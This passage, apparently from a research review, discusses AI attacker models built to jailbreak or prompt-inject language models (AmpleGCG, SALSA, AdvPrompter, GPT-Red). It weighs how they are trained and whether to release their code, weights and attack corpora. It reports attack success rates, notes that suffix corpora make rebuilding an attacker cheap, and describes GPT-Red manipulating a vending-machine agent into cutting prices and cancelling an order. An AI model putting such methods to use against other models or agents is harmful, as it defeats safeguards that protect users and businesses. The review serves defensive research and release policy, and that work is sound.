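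Self-play can also make the defender less helpful. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered the defender's win rate in a test of conversational quality from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary conversation data brought the win rate back up to 38.1%, but raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Self-RedTeam that did not reason before replying answered 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

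### Does the order of replay matter?

DACE's ablation is evidence that replay helps, but it only compares replay with no replay. It does not compare using the threat estimate to choose 32 old attacks with choosing them at random. The two methods could be quite similar, because in a large archive of barely tested attacks, draws based on the threat estimate come close to a random choice among attacks that the defender has never resisted.

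An earlier method also replays attacks in a deliberate order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store cases in which either side failed and give each a priority of

(1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the latest reward, n is how often the case has been replayed, N is the number of stored cases and c sets the weight of the second term. Cases with low rewards and few replays come first, and a case leaves the store once its reward passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that random replay would spend too much time on common failures and neglect rare, dangerous ones. Their defender did very well, with GCG's success on Qwen2.5-7B falling from 85.2% to 1.7%. But this result is for the whole system, so it can't show how much the order contributed.

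The other three methods do not address the question, because Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO train on newly written attacks and CHASE hardens its defender on successful attacks from the current cycle. The clearest evidence that order affects forgetting still comes from Shen and colleagues' experiments on logic, mathematics and coding.

The most dangerous attacks may also not be the best ones to replay. Like attackers trained with GRPO, DACE's defender learns little from a group of replies that all earn the same reward. With groups of four and a yes-or-no reward, an attack that works half the time produces mixed rewards in 88% of groups, compared with 19% for an attack that works 95% of the time. The defender might therefore learn more from attacks of medium difficulty. A direct test would replay the same number of attacks from one archive, chosen at random, by threat or by difficulty, and measure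 forgetting on archived attacks held out from all three replay sets.

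## Who released what, and the case for and against

An attacker model is useful both for hardening a target model and for misusing it, so every group that trains one has to decide what to publish. Besides the paper, the group can release its code, which lets others repeat the searches or the training. It can also release the attack corpus, the successful attacks that the model learned from, or the weights, which let others run the trained attacker themselves. Alternatively, it can keep the weights and offer hosted access, where approved users send requests to an attacker running on the group's own computers.

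### What each group published

The AmpleGCG paper seems to contradict itself about release. In the introduction, Liao and Sun (2024) link to their models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. In the reproducibility statement, they say they plan not to put the trained generator online, because malicious users could quickly turn it against open and commercial models. They plan to publish their search code and might give the generator to verified organizations on request.

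The two passages are compatible because the link leads to a gated page. According to a notice on Hugging Face in November 2024, visitors had to log in, accept conditions and share their contact details before downloading the files. Liao and Sun say in the notes to their public code that they have not released the generator "in the wild" and that they alone decide who gets access.

Kumar and colleagues say in their abstract that they "publicly release" AmpleGCG-Plus and its training data. Later in the paper they call this a controlled release, in which users must state their research affiliation and intended use. The weights came out on August 1, 2024. On August 27, the group also offered millions of GCG suffixes with their test results to anyone whose application it approved. The licenses for the code, data and weights all restrict use.

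Meta published AdvPrompter's code with the paper in April 2024, under a license that forbids commercial use. That version of the paper has no ethics statement. The code is enough to produce a working attacker, since Kumar and colleagues trained their own AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B as a baseline.

Access to the 2026 systems ranges from public code to complete secrecy. Rajput and Subramanyam promise to share SALSA's generator and data with academic researchers only. Yin and colleagues published the code for the attacker they trained against GPT-5.6-Terra. In their ethics statement, they say they ran every test in a sandbox with invented tasks, but they do not mention any limits on access.

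OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys, to prevent people from abusing the malicious abilities it trained into the attacker. According to Techzine, OpenAI also wants to keep the attack techniques used in training from becoming public. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, also gives the risk of misuse as the reason.

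The table summarizes the terms each group has described. Those for the two AmpleGCG systems date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since.

| System | Code | Attack corpus | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | Search code public | On application | Gated download |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Search code public | On application | Gated download |
| AdvPrompter | Public, non-commercial | Produced by running the code | Trainable from the code |
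| SALSA | Promised, with restricted access | Source collection public | Promised to academics |
| Attacker of Yin and colleagues | Public | None needed | Trainable from the code |
| GPT-Red | Internal | Examples only | Internal |

### How much the gate stops

People requesting AmpleGCG give their name, affiliation, date of birth and intended use on an access form. The only option for intended use is "Research". Applicants also tick a box to accept the license. According to the page, only people and organizations with verified identities will get the model, but nothing on the form verifies an identity. A reviewer could check the affiliations, and the notes to the code suggest that Liao and Sun decide who gets access, though it is unclear how strict they are.

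Even a weak gate deters people who are merely curious and links each download to an account. But an approved user can copy the files, and Liao and Sun have no way to take those copies back.

The gate also covers only the files, so anyone can read the rest of the page without logging in, including code for running the generator and instructions for getting its suffixes past filters that reject gibberish. According to the notes to the search code, researchers can also train a similar generator themselves on the data the code produces.

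### Why the corpus can matter more than the weights

Most of the cost of an imitation-trained attacker comes from finding the attacks. AmpleGCG's search took roughly 543 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,100 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and testing the candidates could more than double that. Someone with only the paper and the code must pay this before training, while someone who also has the corpus of attacks can go straight to fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Releasing the corpus therefore removes most of the cost that withholding the weights was supposed to impose.

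SALSA shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. Ben-Tov and colleagues published their GCG suffixes in a study of why such suffixes work, and Rajput and Subramanyam then trained their generator on 1,686 of them. At about 20 tokens each, the suffixes total some 34,000 tokens, less text than most novels. The paper describes the small generator's design and training settings, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild it on a single graphics card.

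Many attackers would not need to rebuild SALSA. On GPT-4o, suffixes taken directly from its training data had a success rate only 13 percentage points lower than SALSA's, so withholding the weights does fairly little to limit attackers.

Ben-Tov and colleagues may still have been right to publish. Their collection helped them explain how suffixes suppress refusal, which is useful to anyone designing a defense. But releasing a corpus should be a separate decision, even when its creators have no interest in training an attacker. One compromise would be to publish enough suffixes for others to check the findings and share the rest with people who apply for access. Access to the harmfulness scores might also be worth restricting, because they show which suffixes work best.

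Attackers trained by reinforcement learning need no corpus. But if the target is a commercial model, its provider receives all the training queries and could notice the pattern and close the account. Training is therefore a good point to stop misuse, except when someone trains against a downloaded model and relies on the attacks transferring to the commercial one.

### The argument that attacks already exist

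Liao and Sun defend publication partly by arguing that ways around safety training are already widely available online and that any committed team could eventually work out their method. Rajput and Subramanyam similarly describe SALSA as a more efficient way to study a known weakness, not a new kind of attack.

Kumar and colleagues consider the risk of releasing AmpleGCG-Plus low because the GCG code and the AmpleGCG models "have already been publicly released". But months earlier, Liao and Sun, who also co-wrote the AmpleGCG-Plus paper, had said they were restricting access to those same models rather than releasing them publicly.

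The sensible quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. If P is the set of tools already public and H is the expected harm from a set of tools, the marginal risk of releasing a new tool t is

H(P ∪ {t}) − H(P).

Releasing a new attack tool adds nothing if the tool does only what public tools already do. But attack papers generally present their tools as large advances over public attacks, which makes it hard to argue that releasing them adds almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that AmpleGCG-Plus more than triples its predecessor's success on GPT-4, and Rajput and Subramanyam emphasize that SALSA more than doubles the best baseline on GPT-4o.

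Both claims could be true if the extra successes cause little extra harm, either because the answers are useless or because the people who want them can easily find the same information elsewhere. Showing this would require evidence, and none of the four ethics statements (from Liao and Sun, Kumar and colleagues, Rajput and Subramanyam, and Yin and colleagues) cites a measurement of misuse.

The formula also shows how small steps can add up. Suppose the public tools succeed on 40% of requests and each new release adds five percentage points. Each group can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after six releases the tools succeed on 70% of requests.

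Download numbers are a poor substitute for evidence of harm. In November 2024, the counter on AmpleGCG's page showed no downloads in the previous month. This suggests little interest at the time, but the count leaves out earlier downloads and copies that people passed on. Liao and Sun promised to monitor how others apply their findings, and a public record of that monitoring would be more informative.

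A better test would give two groups of people the same time and money to get harmful answers from current models. Both would have the public tools, and one would also have the new attacker. Specialists would then judge how much the answers would help someone cause harm. Attack success rates can't replace this test, because they include many vague or off-topic answers.

### Do defenders need the weights?

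Trained attacker models can find weaknesses that people miss. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a set of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. In another test, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

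This is good evidence that developers benefit from such an attacker, but OpenAI benefited without releasing anything. The training used as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Small companies, academic researchers and people who build products on open models need a public release more than OpenAI does, because they can't train anything comparable.

If a malicious team can easily rebuild a weaker attacker model like SALSA from public data, so can defenders. Rajput and Subramanyam did something close to this when they trained their own AmpleGCG-Plus for comparison. Withholding the weights of such a model therefore offers little protection and does little damage to research. It mainly affects people on both sides who have little skill or computing power.

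Rajput and Subramanyam say that their controlled release will raise the barrier to casual use. This is plausible, but the barrier may be lower than it sounds. A casual user can paste a working suffix found online into a chatbot, which takes much less skill than running a generator. A generator adds the ability to supply new suffixes after the provider blocks the old ones. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Training AdvPrompter against a model the size of Vicuna-13B takes about 40 processor-hours, or $80 at the price assumed above, and the code is public.

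Another argument against release is that an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but being able to generate many attacks easily makes rare failures more dangerous.

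Defenders have a reason to want many attacker models, because training on one generator's attacks often leaves a model vulnerable to attacks from others. If defenders get each attacker model first, they can train against it before anyone else can use it. This supports delaying a release, or sharing with defenders first, more than it supports permanent secrecy.

### How quickly attacks go out of date

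A released attacker should become less useful as developers update their models. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Rajput and Subramanyam expect SALSA to need new data and retraining as safety training changes.

Updating a model does not always make it more resistant to these attacks. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG broke the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 74% of requests and the January 2024 version on 92%. Meta reported that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists prompt injection better than version 1.2, but the attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained against 1.2 had a success rate only about eight percentage points lower on 1.3. A new version probably makes an attack obsolete only if the developer has trained the model against similar attacks.

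Code stays useful longer than weights because anyone can rerun it against a new model. The common practice of publishing the code but restricting access to the weights therefore withholds the part likely to become outdated first. This can still be reasonable, because the weights are the part an unskilled person can use immediately, and a delay gives developers time to respond.

Updates don't reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so those copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat will always be vulnerable to the suffixes that AmpleGCG learned from it. But someone who has a model's weights hardly needs an attacker model, because they can fine-tune the model to comply. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which 10 to 100 training examples were enough to disrupt a model's safety training.

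The permanent weakness matters more when someone other than the attacker runs the model. A company might build a customer service chatbot or an email agent on an old open model. An outsider can't fine-tune the company's copy, but can download the same weights, develop attacks on them in private and use them on the company's system. Only the company can fix this, by adding safeguards or changing the model, and it has to learn of the problem first.

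### Notice and staged access

Security researchers who find a software bug often tell the vendor privately and wait for a fix before publishing. OpenAI disclosed the vending machine's flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published its results. It had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before announcing GPT-Red. Yin and colleagues do not mention notifying the developers whose models they broke, though they may have done so without reporting it.

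An attacker model fits this procedure less well than a bug does. It can produce any number of attacks, and the remedy may be another round of training rather than a patch. For that training, the developer would need a large sample of attacks or access to the attacker itself, not just a short description of the problem.

Staged access already exists for other sensitive systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed. A helpful-only model can answer harmful requests without an attack, so sharing one probably takes as much trust as sharing an attacker. A similar arrangement for GPT-Red would let outsiders check results like the 0.05% failure rate, which currently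 come only from OpenAI.

Hosted access could extend this to smaller developers. They could submit a model for testing while OpenAI or another owner kept the weights, logged every request and cut off anyone who misused the service. The owner could report the kinds of weakness it found and supply only as many attacks as the developer needed for training. The limit would matter because users could save the attacks and train an imitation on them, and SALSA needed only 1,686 short strings.
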